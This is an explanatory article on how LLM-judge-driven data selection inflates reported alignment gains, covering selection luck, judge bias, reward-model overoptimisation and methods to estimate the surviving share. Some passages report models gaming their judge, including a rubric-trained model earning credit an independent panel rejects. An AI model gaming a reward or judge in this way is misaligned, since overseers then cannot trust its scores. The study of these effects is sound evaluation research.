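# How much alignment gain survives when data selection is tuned against an automated judge

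## What does it mean to tune data selection against a judge?

Data selection means choosing which examples a language model learns from. Developers often make that choice with a second language model, called an LLM judge, which they prompt to score an answer or pick the better of two. Many also use an LLM judge to evaluate the trained model. If they use the same judge for both, or two closely related ones, a higher score can mean that the trained model improved, that it scored well by chance on a small test, or that it learned to match the judge's preferences.

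*TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline. The researchers took Alpaca-52k, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and grouped the examples by topic. Within each group, GPT-4 compared examples two at a time and gave each a score from 1 to 100. The researchers kept 1,000 high-scoring examples and trained LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on them. GPT-4 then compared the new model's answers with those of rival models on five sets of test questions. The new model won an average of 54.4% of comparisons, with ties allowed, against a model trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers.

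On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark whose judge is a later version of GPT-4, the new model won 6.21% of comparisons against a much stronger model. A model trained on all 52,000 examples won 2.74%, and one trained on the 1,000 longest answers won 3.16%. The reported gain, meaning the improvement in published score over a baseline, is therefore 3.47 percentage points over the full-collection model and 3.05 over the longest-answers model. The smaller figure is fairer because He and colleagues ran 15 passes over their 1,000 examples and only 3 over the full collection, so the larger figure reflects a different training schedule as well as the choice of data.

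### What a judge does, and what a win rate is

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe the two main judging formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. For example, a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then rate the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity.

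In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing every pair soon takes many judgments. The order of the two answers can also sway the verdict, so evaluators usually run each comparison in both orders. Grading each answer on its own takes fewer judgments, but the grades can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes.

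Pairwise verdicts usually end up as a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define it as

$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over prompts } x \text{ of } f(z_m, z_b, x),$$

where $z_m$ is the model's answer, $z_b$ is the baseline's answer and $f$ is the judge's probability of preferring $z_m$. A baseline compared with itself scores 50%.

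Longer answers tend to win comparisons decided by an automated judge. In a test by Dubois and colleagues, one GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they use a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both sets of answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. With the correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

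*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction's regression needs both long and short answers from every model to separate length from quality, and that AlpacaEval does not check that it has them.

The TACOS figures appear to be plain win rates, not corrected for answer length. TACOS lists an older model, Alpaca-7B, at 2.59%, which matches the uncorrected score of 2.6% reported by Dubois and colleagues, not the length-controlled 5.9%. The lack of correction matters because the average answer grew from 586 characters after training on the full collection to 1,563 after training on the selected examples. Length can't fully explain the win rates, though, because the model trained on the longest answers wrote even more, 1,810 characters on average, and won about half as often.

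### Three common benchmarks

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten for each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning, maths and coding. One item is a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, followed by a request to rewrite it with every sentence starting with A. GPT-4 typically grades the answers from 1 to 10, so the result is an average grade, not a win rate.

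AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 single instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4 Turbo. The 3.47-point gain in TACOS amounts to about 28 extra wins in 805 comparisons.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts drawn from 200,000 that users had sent to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and the researchers sampled from the topics that scored well. The judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then rates its preference between the model's answer and a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order. GPT-4 Turbo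 also served as a judge, so it influenced both the choice of prompts and the grading.

The benchmark has since changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) describes the hard prompts in version 2.0 as 253 coding and 247 maths problems. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini, and the official judge is Google's Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. Two "Arena-Hard" scores from different years may therefore be based on different questions and different judges.

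### How the selected data reaches the model

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on prompts paired with desired answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. To select this data with a judge, developers have it score the pairs, then discard those with low scores.

Preference optimisation uses preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as better. The best-known recipe here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, without first training a separate model to predict preferences. For a prompt $x$ with better answer $y_w$ and worse answer $y_l$, training minimises

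$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from that copy. An LLM judge can choose which answer is $y_w$, or which pairs to keep.

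Demonstrations are example questions and answers that a developer places in the prompt to show the model how to respond. They involve no training, so their effect ends when the developer removes them. To select demonstrations, a developer tries several sets and keeps the one that leads to the highest-scoring answers. Developers can choose the wording of a prompt in the same way.

### What "alignment gain" means here

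Research on data selection mostly measures something narrower than the usual sense of alignment, which is that an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) observes that many papers on training methods and data curation rely mainly or entirely on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In such a paper, an alignment gain means that a judge rates the model's answers to open-ended questions more highly, which mostly reflects helpfulness and instruction following. The judge's instructions may mention accuracy or safety, but a single overall score does not show whether either improved.

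"Data quality" has a similar problem. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) call the term underspecified and define it by usefulness in training, which they measure partly by how well the trained model predicts unseen text and partly by LLM judges' scores. This working definition is reasonable, but where a judge's score is the only measure, "high-quality data" means data that raises the trained model's score from that judge.

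### How selection and reporting overlap

The selection judge produces the scores used to choose which data to keep, and the reporting judge produces the scores published as the result. The more the two judges have in common, the less independent evidence the published score provides.

The overlap is greatest when the same judge scores the same test prompts both to select data and to evaluate the trained model. In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama-3-70B to compare the answers of the model in training with those of three other models. Where the model in training lost, the winning answer became training data. The same judge then scored the trained models on WizardArena, a test of 2,000 prompts. They also used WizardArena to choose which model would start the next round and to compare different cut-offs for keeping data. They removed training instructions that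 closely resembled test prompts, which guards against memorised questions but not against repeatedly choosing whatever happened to score well with this judge on these 2,000 prompts. In the related field of search evaluation, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) treats putting the evaluating classifier inside the system under test as training on the test set, which invalidates the evaluation.

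If the developer keeps the same judge but tests on new prompts, luck on particular questions no longer inflates the score, but the judge's preferences still can. TACOS used this setup in its head-to-head tests, where GPT-4 first scored training examples and then compared answers to questions from other collections.

A developer may also change the judge but keep the rubric, the list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one by one. This removes some quirks of the first model but doesn't fix faults in the criteria. If the rubric awards points for covering many aspects of a question and none for getting to the point, a new judge that follows it will reward the same padding.

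The next case is a reporting judge that has its own instructions but comes from the same model family as the selecting judge, as when GPT-4 selects the data and GPT-4 Turbo produces the AlpacaEval score. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways models can be related: they can be identical, one can be derived from the other (by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs), or both can belong to one family with similar designs and training data. The paper is about how a judge's scores can be biased when it is related to the model that wrote the training answers, but the same distinctions apply to a pair of judges.

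The weakest overlap is a shared style of benchmark. Two judges from different companies, with different instructions and prompts, may still both compare pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended questions. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports results from GPT-4.1-mini on the same five test collections that TACOS used. Any trait that generally does well in this format, such as a tidy layout, could raise scores under both judges.

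This order is a rule of thumb. Two versions of one model with a shared rubric are probably closer to "same judge" than to anything further down. Other designs largely avoid the problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects data by its effect on the model's gradients, the signals that drive training. It uses judges (GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B) only afterwards, with five human annotators as a check. *MetaCurate* (2026) tunes its data filter to agree with a fixed judge, but evaluates the trained model by how many coding tasks it resolves.

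### The surviving share

The surviving share puts a number on how well a gain holds up:

$$\text{surviving share} = \frac{\text{gain on an independent measure}}{\text{reported gain}}.$$

The independent measure may be a held-out judge that was not used in selection, or a human audit in which people compare outputs from the selected system and the baseline without knowing which is which.

Part of a gain may be selection luck, which disappears when the same judge scores new test prompts. If a developer tries twenty datasets and keeps the top scorer, the winning score is on average too high, because that dataset won partly by happening to suit the original prompts. Another part may be judge-specific overfitting, which persists on new prompts because the judge's preferences are stable, but disappears under an independent judge. The remainder can still contain shared judge error, a preference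 that several judges have in common and that careful human assessment does not support. If every available judge favours long, confident answers even when they contain mistakes, adding more judges will not reveal the error.

In an invented example, selection raises a model's win rate under the selection judge from 30% to 40%. The same judge measures a gain of 7 points on fresh prompts, so 3 of the original 10 were luck. An independent judge measures 5 points on those fresh prompts, so 2 points were overfitting to the selection judge. A careful human audit measures 4, which leaves 1 point of error shared by the two judges. The surviving share of the original gain is 0.4 by the human audit and 0.5 by the independent judge, so a reported share means little unless the measure is named. In real data, each of these gains also has its own sampling error. The share can exceed 1 if the human audit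 measures a larger gain than the selection judge did, or fall below 0 if people prefer the baseline.

The division makes sense only when both gains are on the same scale. Dividing a rise of half a grade on MT-Bench by a rise of five points in win rate does not give the share of the gain that survives. The second measure is also not always independent. To guard against judge bias, He and colleagues computed ROUGE and BLEU, two older metrics that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, but the reference texts were GPT-4's answers. A higher score therefore partly reflects resemblance to the model that selected the data, so it cannot be used as the numerator.

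## Why does selection overstate the gain, and how can the excess be estimated?

Luck inflates the winner's score even when the judge is fair. This happens whenever someone picks the best of several options using imperfect estimates.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. In its simplest case, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option and believes its estimate will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

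Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but slowly. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 standard deviations when the true values lie one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they lie two apart. (The original paper had 0.22 and 0.05.) At a separation of one, the analyst finds the best option 73% of the time. Picking the top scorer is usually still the right decision, even though its score tends to overstate its value.

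### Splitting a score into quality, taste and noise

Suppose a developer has $k$ candidate datasets, trains a model on each, and has one judge score all the models on the same test prompts. Each candidate's score has three parts:

$$S = Q + B + E.$$

$Q$ is true quality, the score that careful human assessment would give. $B$ is the judge's persistent bias, the average amount by which it would overrate or underrate the candidate over all possible prompts, perhaps because the candidate's answers are long. $E$ is noise from the finite set of prompts and from randomness in the answers and verdicts. If the same judge scores answers to new prompts, $Q$ and $B$ stay the same and $E$ is drawn again.

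Assume that the three parts are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with variances $\sigma_Q^2$, $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. The score $S$ is then normal too, and its variance $\sigma_S^2$ is the sum of the three. The highest of $k$ scores exceeds the average candidate's score by an expected

$$c_k\,\sigma_S,$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 candidates, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

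To find how much of this is quality, consider the best prediction of $Q$ from $S$. For normal variables it is a straight line with slope $\text{Cov}(Q,S)/\text{Var}(S)$. Since $Q$ is independent of $B$ and $E$, the covariance is just $\sigma_Q^2$. The developer chose the winner by looking only at $S$, so the winner's expected quality lies on that line. Its expected advantage in true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2+\sigma_E^2}\; c_k\,\sigma_S.$$

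The fraction in front is the share of the apparent gain that is real, and it doesn't depend on $k$. Trying 100 datasets instead of 10 raises the apparent and real gains in the same proportion, so the excess grows in points but stays the same share of the apparent gain.

The fraction is also the square of the correlation between score and quality among the candidates. Selecting with a perfect judge would give a gain of $c_k\sigma_Q$, and selecting with the real judge gives that gain multiplied by the correlation, $\sigma_Q/\sigma_S$. The correlation is therefore a quick check on whether a judge is good enough to select with, as long as it is measured among the candidates.

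*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how much a correlation computed over all prompts can overstate a judge's ability to choose between answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over the whole collection, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the higher correlation came from prompts whose answers were all good or all bad, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick, not far from the 27% that the normal model predicts. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall, because the judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. In a separate test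 on matched pairs, asking the judge to compare the two answers directly raised the captured share from 21% to 61%.

### A worked example

In an example with 20 candidate datasets scored by win rate, the standard deviations are 2 points for quality, 1.5 for taste and 2 for noise. The noise value is roughly the standard error of a win rate near 50% on 625 prompts. The variances sum to 4 + 2.25 + 4 = 10.25, so $\sigma_S$ is about 3.2 and the apparent gain is 1.87 × 3.2, or about 6.0 points.

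Consider a second judge that took no part in the selection. Suppose that 1.0 of the first judge's taste variance of 2.25 comes from preferences both judges share, and the other 1.25 from preferences only the first has. The second judge also has preferences of its own, but these did not influence the selection, so on average they neither raise nor lower the score it gives the winner.

| Who measures the gain | Variance that counts | Expected gain (points) |
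|---|---|---|
| Selection judge, original prompts | 4 + 2.25 + 4 = 10.25 | 6.0 |
| Selection judge, fresh prompts | 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 | 3.6 |
| Second judge, fresh prompts | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2.9 |
| True quality | 4 | 2.3 |

Selection luck accounts for 2.3 points of the loss, judge-specific overfitting for 0.7, and error shared by both judges for 0.6. The true share of the gain that survives is 0.39. Measured with the second judge, it is 0.49, which is too high because the second judge makes some of the same errors as the first.

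Using four times as many test prompts would halve the noise to 1 point. The apparent gain would then fall from 6.0 to 5.0, while the real gain would rise from 2.3 to 2.8. A developer whose reported gains shrink after enlarging the test set may therefore be choosing better data. Even with unlimited prompts, the real gain could not exceed 3.0, because more prompts would not remove the judge's bias.

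Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the luck part of this model. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, for tasks with fixed correct answers and no judge, so there was no taste term. They scored the rewrites on 600 questions, using some to pick a winner and the rest to measure how good it really was. Over nine settings, the formula that assumes a normal distribution of effects predicted what fraction of the winner's measured advantage over its rivals was real, with an average error of 0.064. Using the actual distribution instead cut the error to 0.034, because a few very bad rewrites had given it a long lower tail. When only 16 questions were used to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage was real.

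### Overoptimisation: when more selection makes things worse

In the normal model, a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a version of the formula with only quality and noise, but also shows experimentally that quality can fall as the score rises.

Their judges were reward models, language models trained on comparisons between answers to output a numerical score. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy with both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which samples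 $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-$n$, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so held up better.

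Independent normal noise cannot produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

By this measure, choosing among 20 candidates is mild selection, with a divergence of about 2.0 compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. But the comparison is loose, because the candidates here are datasets rather than single answers, and a developer may already have filtered heavily within each one. For example, TACOS kept 1,000 examples out of about 52,000.

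*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, also describes methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Correcting for length during training did not remove the decline in win rate.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, with $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Raising $K$ above about $\log M$ therefore adds no further gain and risks overfitting to the proxy. Their formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. They conclude that reward optimisation behaves much like choosing among normal variables with noisy feedback,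 which supports the simple model above.

Most of this evidence is limited because its "gold" standard is another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) is closer to the present topic because it uses LLM judges as the training signal, but its follow-up check used another judge from the same Qwen3 family, on 40 prompts per setting, with no human evaluation. Such experiments can measure luck and judge-specific overfitting, but they cannot detect errors that the proxy and the gold model share.

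### What breaks the model

**Heavy-tailed judge error.** A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the judge's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than that of quality, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a cut-off falls back to the pool average as the cut-off rises. This happens because an extremely high score most likely comes from an extreme error. If the independent error has a light enough tail, expected quality keeps rising for as long as better candidates exist.

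Of the two reward models tested, the smaller one looked light-tailed on random strings of text. The larger one looked light-tailed on text written by a chatbot but gave ambiguous results on random strings. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a worse case, in which further selection lowers quality. But *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-$n$ avoids the most severe failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores.

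Win rates can't go above 100%, so the practical worry is a rare, large misjudgement. Suppose the worked example is unchanged, except that the whole taste variance of 2.25 now comes from a 1-in-20 chance that a dataset hits a weakness of the judge and gets about 7 extra points. A pool of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one such dataset. By a rough calculation, the apparent gain rises to about 6.7 points and the real gain drops to 1.8. A developer who knew only the variances would still expect a real gain of 2.3 points, because the variances haven't changed.

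The real gain, in points, is larger if the judge tends to overrate good candidates and smaller if it tends to overrate bad ones. In the worked example, a correlation of −0.5 between the judge's taste and quality lowers the real gain from 2.3 to 1.7 points, and a correlation of +0.5 raises it to 2.8. In this model, selection makes quality worse only if taste varies more than quality and the correlation is strongly negative.

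The size of the error can also depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the judge's error has a variance of 4 for candidates whose quality lies between −1 and 1, with no error outside that range. The judge's error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails. Extreme selection still gains nothing, because almost all the highest scores belong to middling candidates with large errors. Kwa and colleagues think some dependence of this kind explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

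*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). Choosing the top scorer then helps at first and later hurts, with the turning point at roughly

$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

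If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.5, the turning point comes at about 7 samples. If the spreads differ by only 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. A small change in the judge's reliability on bad answers can therefore determine whether a search is safe or harmful.

The formula measures the gain over the average candidate, but papers usually report the gain over a baseline outside the candidate pool, such as training on the full collection. The surviving share depends on this baseline, even when the selection is equally good. If the average candidate in the worked example is truly 2 points worse than the baseline, the apparent gain is 4.0 and the real gain is 0.3, so the surviving share is 0.08. If the average candidate is 2 points better, the gains are 8.0 and 4.3, and the share is 0.54.

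Reporting only favorable results overstates the gain even when there is just one candidate dataset. Suppose a new dataset is truly one standard error worse than the baseline, and the developer reports it only if it scores better. Hu and Tang calculate that the reported results overstate the effect by about 1.5 standard errors.

We can look for some of these failures directly. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking how true quality varies with score rank inside the candidate pool, especially near the top. This requires trustworthy labels for a sample of candidates, but it does not assume that any distribution is normal.

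### Rescoring step by step

In practice nobody knows the three variances. A developer can still estimate the losses by scoring the same two systems, the baseline and the winner, several times over:

1. Record the gain that the selection judge reported on the original prompts. Call it $G_0$.
2. Have both systems answer fresh prompts from the same source, and have the selection judge score them. This gives $G_1$, and $G_0 - G_1$ estimates selection luck.
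3. Give those same answers to a held-out judge. This gives $G_2$, and $G_1 - G_2$ estimates judge-specific overfitting.
4. Have people compare those same answers without knowing which system wrote which. This gives $G_3$, and $G_2 - G_3$ estimates shared judge error.

The last step can require many human comparisons, because it has to detect a difference of only a point or two. All four gains also have to be on the same scale.

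In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) carried out the second step for a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. An automatic optimiser rewrote the system's prompts and chose among seven versions on 24 tasks. LLM judges did much of the scoring. The score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on those tasks, a gain of 0.202. On 500 fresh tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079, or about 39% of the gain on the original tasks.

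The baseline's score also rose, from 0.672 to 0.702. If the researchers had rescored only the winner and kept the old baseline score, they would have calculated a gain of 0.109, which is more than a third too high.

A loss on fresh prompts can come from memorisation as well as luck. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of answers memorised from the training questions, which would stop working on new topics. But Lumer and colleagues found that the memorised text earned no reward even on the questions it came from, so they attributed the loss to choosing the prompt on a small set with a noisy judge.

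Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) offer a useful template for the third step in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to satisfy rubrics for medical and science questions, with one LLM judge giving the rewards, and had a panel of three judges from different companies check the results. The training judge and the panel received the same prompts, answers and rubrics, so any gap had to come from the judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% late in training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

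A drawback of keeping the rubric fixed is that its faults affect both sides equally. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the rubric and asked strong judges which answers were better overall, the judges preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

### If there are no fresh prompts

When a benchmark has no spare questions, the simplest solution is to split its questions in two, choose the winner on one half and score it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeats the split many times and averages the results. It applies this to prompt tuning on multiple-choice maths and law questions, with 11 open models. The winner's score on the data used to choose it was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Part of that gap arises because the reference value spreads its weight over several good candidates instead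 of taking only the top one. Even so, for one tuning method on the maths questions, the usual practice of reporting the winner's score on that same data correctly showed whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for the repeated splits.

Resampling can also estimate the excess. The ordinary bootstrap draws a new set of prompts at random from the existing set, with repeats, and measures how the result changes. It works badly when several candidates are nearly tied, because it treats the observed leader as truly ahead even if the lead is luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) draw fewer prompts than the benchmark contains, about 410 for AlpacaEval, which has 805. They pick a winner on each smaller set, measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full set, and scale the excess down to account for the full set's larger size.

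They applied this to 14 public benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2, and estimated that the top model's score was between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. The upper end is larger than the 3.47-point gain that TACOS reports over training on the full collection. When they checked the method by splitting benchmarks in half, it reduced the typical error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

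A developer who has kept every candidate's score on every prompt can also shrink the winner's advantage, using an approach similar to the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. The developer estimates the noise from how much the differences between candidates vary from prompt to prompt, then subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the candidates' average scores to estimate the real variance. In runs with 16 test questions, this brought Hu and Tang's estimates for the winners to within 0.6 points of the winners' held-out results on average, down from 5.0. Estimates from a single run were much less precise.

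None of these methods can detect a judge's consistent bias toward a dataset. If a judge overrates a dataset on every prompt, the dataset's scores look like those of a good one, and resampling them can't reveal the difference. Detecting the bias requires a different judge or a person.

### A random-selection arm

Rescoring shows whether the winner beats the baseline, but not whether selection was the reason. Training on 1,000 examples for 15 passes may work better than training on 52,000 for 3, whichever 1,000 the developer picks.

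A random-selection arm can show how much of the gain comes from selection. The developer draws the same number of examples at random from the same collection, trains with the same settings, and scores the result at every step along with the baseline and the winner. The random arm's gain over the baseline comes from the budget and the training recipe, and only the winner's gain over the random arm comes from selection. This comparison also helps when the baseline is outside the pool, because random draws estimate the average candidate, provided the candidates are themselves subsets of that kind.

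One random dataset isn't enough to measure the gain against. In the worked example, the true quality of a single random dataset has a standard deviation of 2 points, nearly as large as the real gain of 2.3. Averaging five random datasets reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9.

### The crossed design

A held-out judge can make a gain look smaller because it scores down some trait of the one model being tested, even if selection did not inflate the gain. A crossed design averages out some of this effect by giving two judges the same role. Judge A selects one dataset and judge B selects another, from the same candidates and with the same budget. The developer trains a model on each dataset, and both judges score both models on fresh prompts.

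| | Score from judge A | Score from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on A's choice | AA = 60 | AB = 55 |
| Model trained on B's choice | BA = 54 | BB = 58 |

The selecting judge comes first in each label. Judge A puts its own choice ahead by 6 points, and judge B puts its own choice ahead by 3. The judge-specific part is half the sum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(AA - BA) + (BB - AB)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(60-54) + (58-55)\big] = 4.5 \text{ points}.$$

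This works because each score is the sum of the judge's overall leniency, the model's true quality, and the judge's bias for or against that model. Leniency cancels within each difference because the same judge gave both scores. Quality cancels when the differences are added, because the first contains the quality of A's model minus that of B's and the second contains the reverse. What remains is the average bonus a judge gives the model it selected, compared with the other judge. In the normal model, this has the same expected value as the loss in the third rescoring step, which is 0.7 points in the worked example. A result of 4.5 would suggest serious overfitting.

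Preferences that the judges share also disappear from the result. If two judges both overrate long answers, the result can be zero even though both select bad data, so this design can't replace human assessment.

The cancellation also assumes that a one-point difference in score reflects the same difference in quality for both judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives each judge its own sensitivity, which sets how strongly its verdicts respond to a given difference in quality. If B responds half as strongly as A, and A's choice is truly 2 points better, 0.5 points of that difference remain in the result and look like overfitting. Fresh prompts are also essential, because on the original prompts luck would inflate AA and BB, the two scores that decided the selection, but not the others.

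### How sure can one be of the surviving share?

Each gain needs an interval, and a paired bootstrap is the natural way to compute one. It starts with the winner's score minus the baseline's on each fresh prompt. It then draws as many of these differences as there are prompts, with replacement, and averages them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Using differences removes the variation that comes from some prompts being harder than others, which would otherwise widen the interval. Lumer and colleagues used this method to obtain an interval of 0.051 to 0.107 around their gain of 0.079.

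The losses need intervals as well. For the loss between two judges, each draw should use the same prompts for both, because their verdicts are usually positively correlated. Comparing two separate intervals by eye ignores this correlation and can make a clear loss look doubtful.

It is harder to put an interval around $G_0$, because the prompts used to calculate it were also used to choose the winner. A standard interval ignores that choice. When Zhang and colleagues simulated nearly tied candidates and always selected the top scorer, 95% intervals covered the true value 89.8% of the time.

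A bootstrap over prompts also doesn't capture how the gain would vary if the developer ran the selection and training again, so it's worth repeating the whole process. Lumer and colleagues did this three times and found an average gain of 0.107, compared with 0.079 in their main run. The bootstrap doesn't account for the judges' preferences either. In simulations by Xu, Tan and colleagues, when an analysis pools several judges and wrongly treats them as equally reliable, more data narrows the intervals around a wrong answer, and they contain the true value less and less often.

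The surviving share is the least stable number because it divides one uncertain gain by another. If the reported gain is 6.0 points and the independent gain is 2.3, each with a standard error of 1, the share is 0.39, with an approximate interval from 0.04 to 0.74. If the gains are 1.5 and 0.6 with the same errors, the share is about the same, but the reported gain is negative in roughly 7% of resamples, and the ratio swings between large positive and large negative values. A percentage then means very little, and it's better to give the losses in points.

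The share of a gain that survives can be uncertain even when the gain is fairly large. For the 3.47-point gain in TACOS, the standard error is about 1 point if each of the 805 verdicts counts as a win or a loss and the two models' results are independent. That puts the gain between about 1.5 and 5.5 points. If an independent judge found a gain of exactly 2 points, the surviving share could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4.

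## Did instruction data filtered by a model's quality score stay better?

AlpaGasus, a filtered version of the Alpaca collection, is the best-known case of choosing training data by a judge's score. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade all 52,002 Alpaca examples and trained Meta's LLaMA models on those with the highest grades. They also trained on randomly selected examples, tried a second judge for selection and included a human comparison, so we can run some of the checks from the previous section.

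### How ChatGPT selected and GPT-4 reported

ChatGPT rated the accuracy of answers one at a time, from 0 to 5, and explained each score after giving it. Chen and colleagues looked at the distribution of scores and chose to keep every example that scored at least 4.5. This left 9,229 examples, or 17.75% of the collection. An empty answer to a request for a company logo got 2.0. The accuracy score also partly measured thoroughness, since a mostly accurate comparison of commercial and investment banks got only 4.0, with the comment that it could use more detail.

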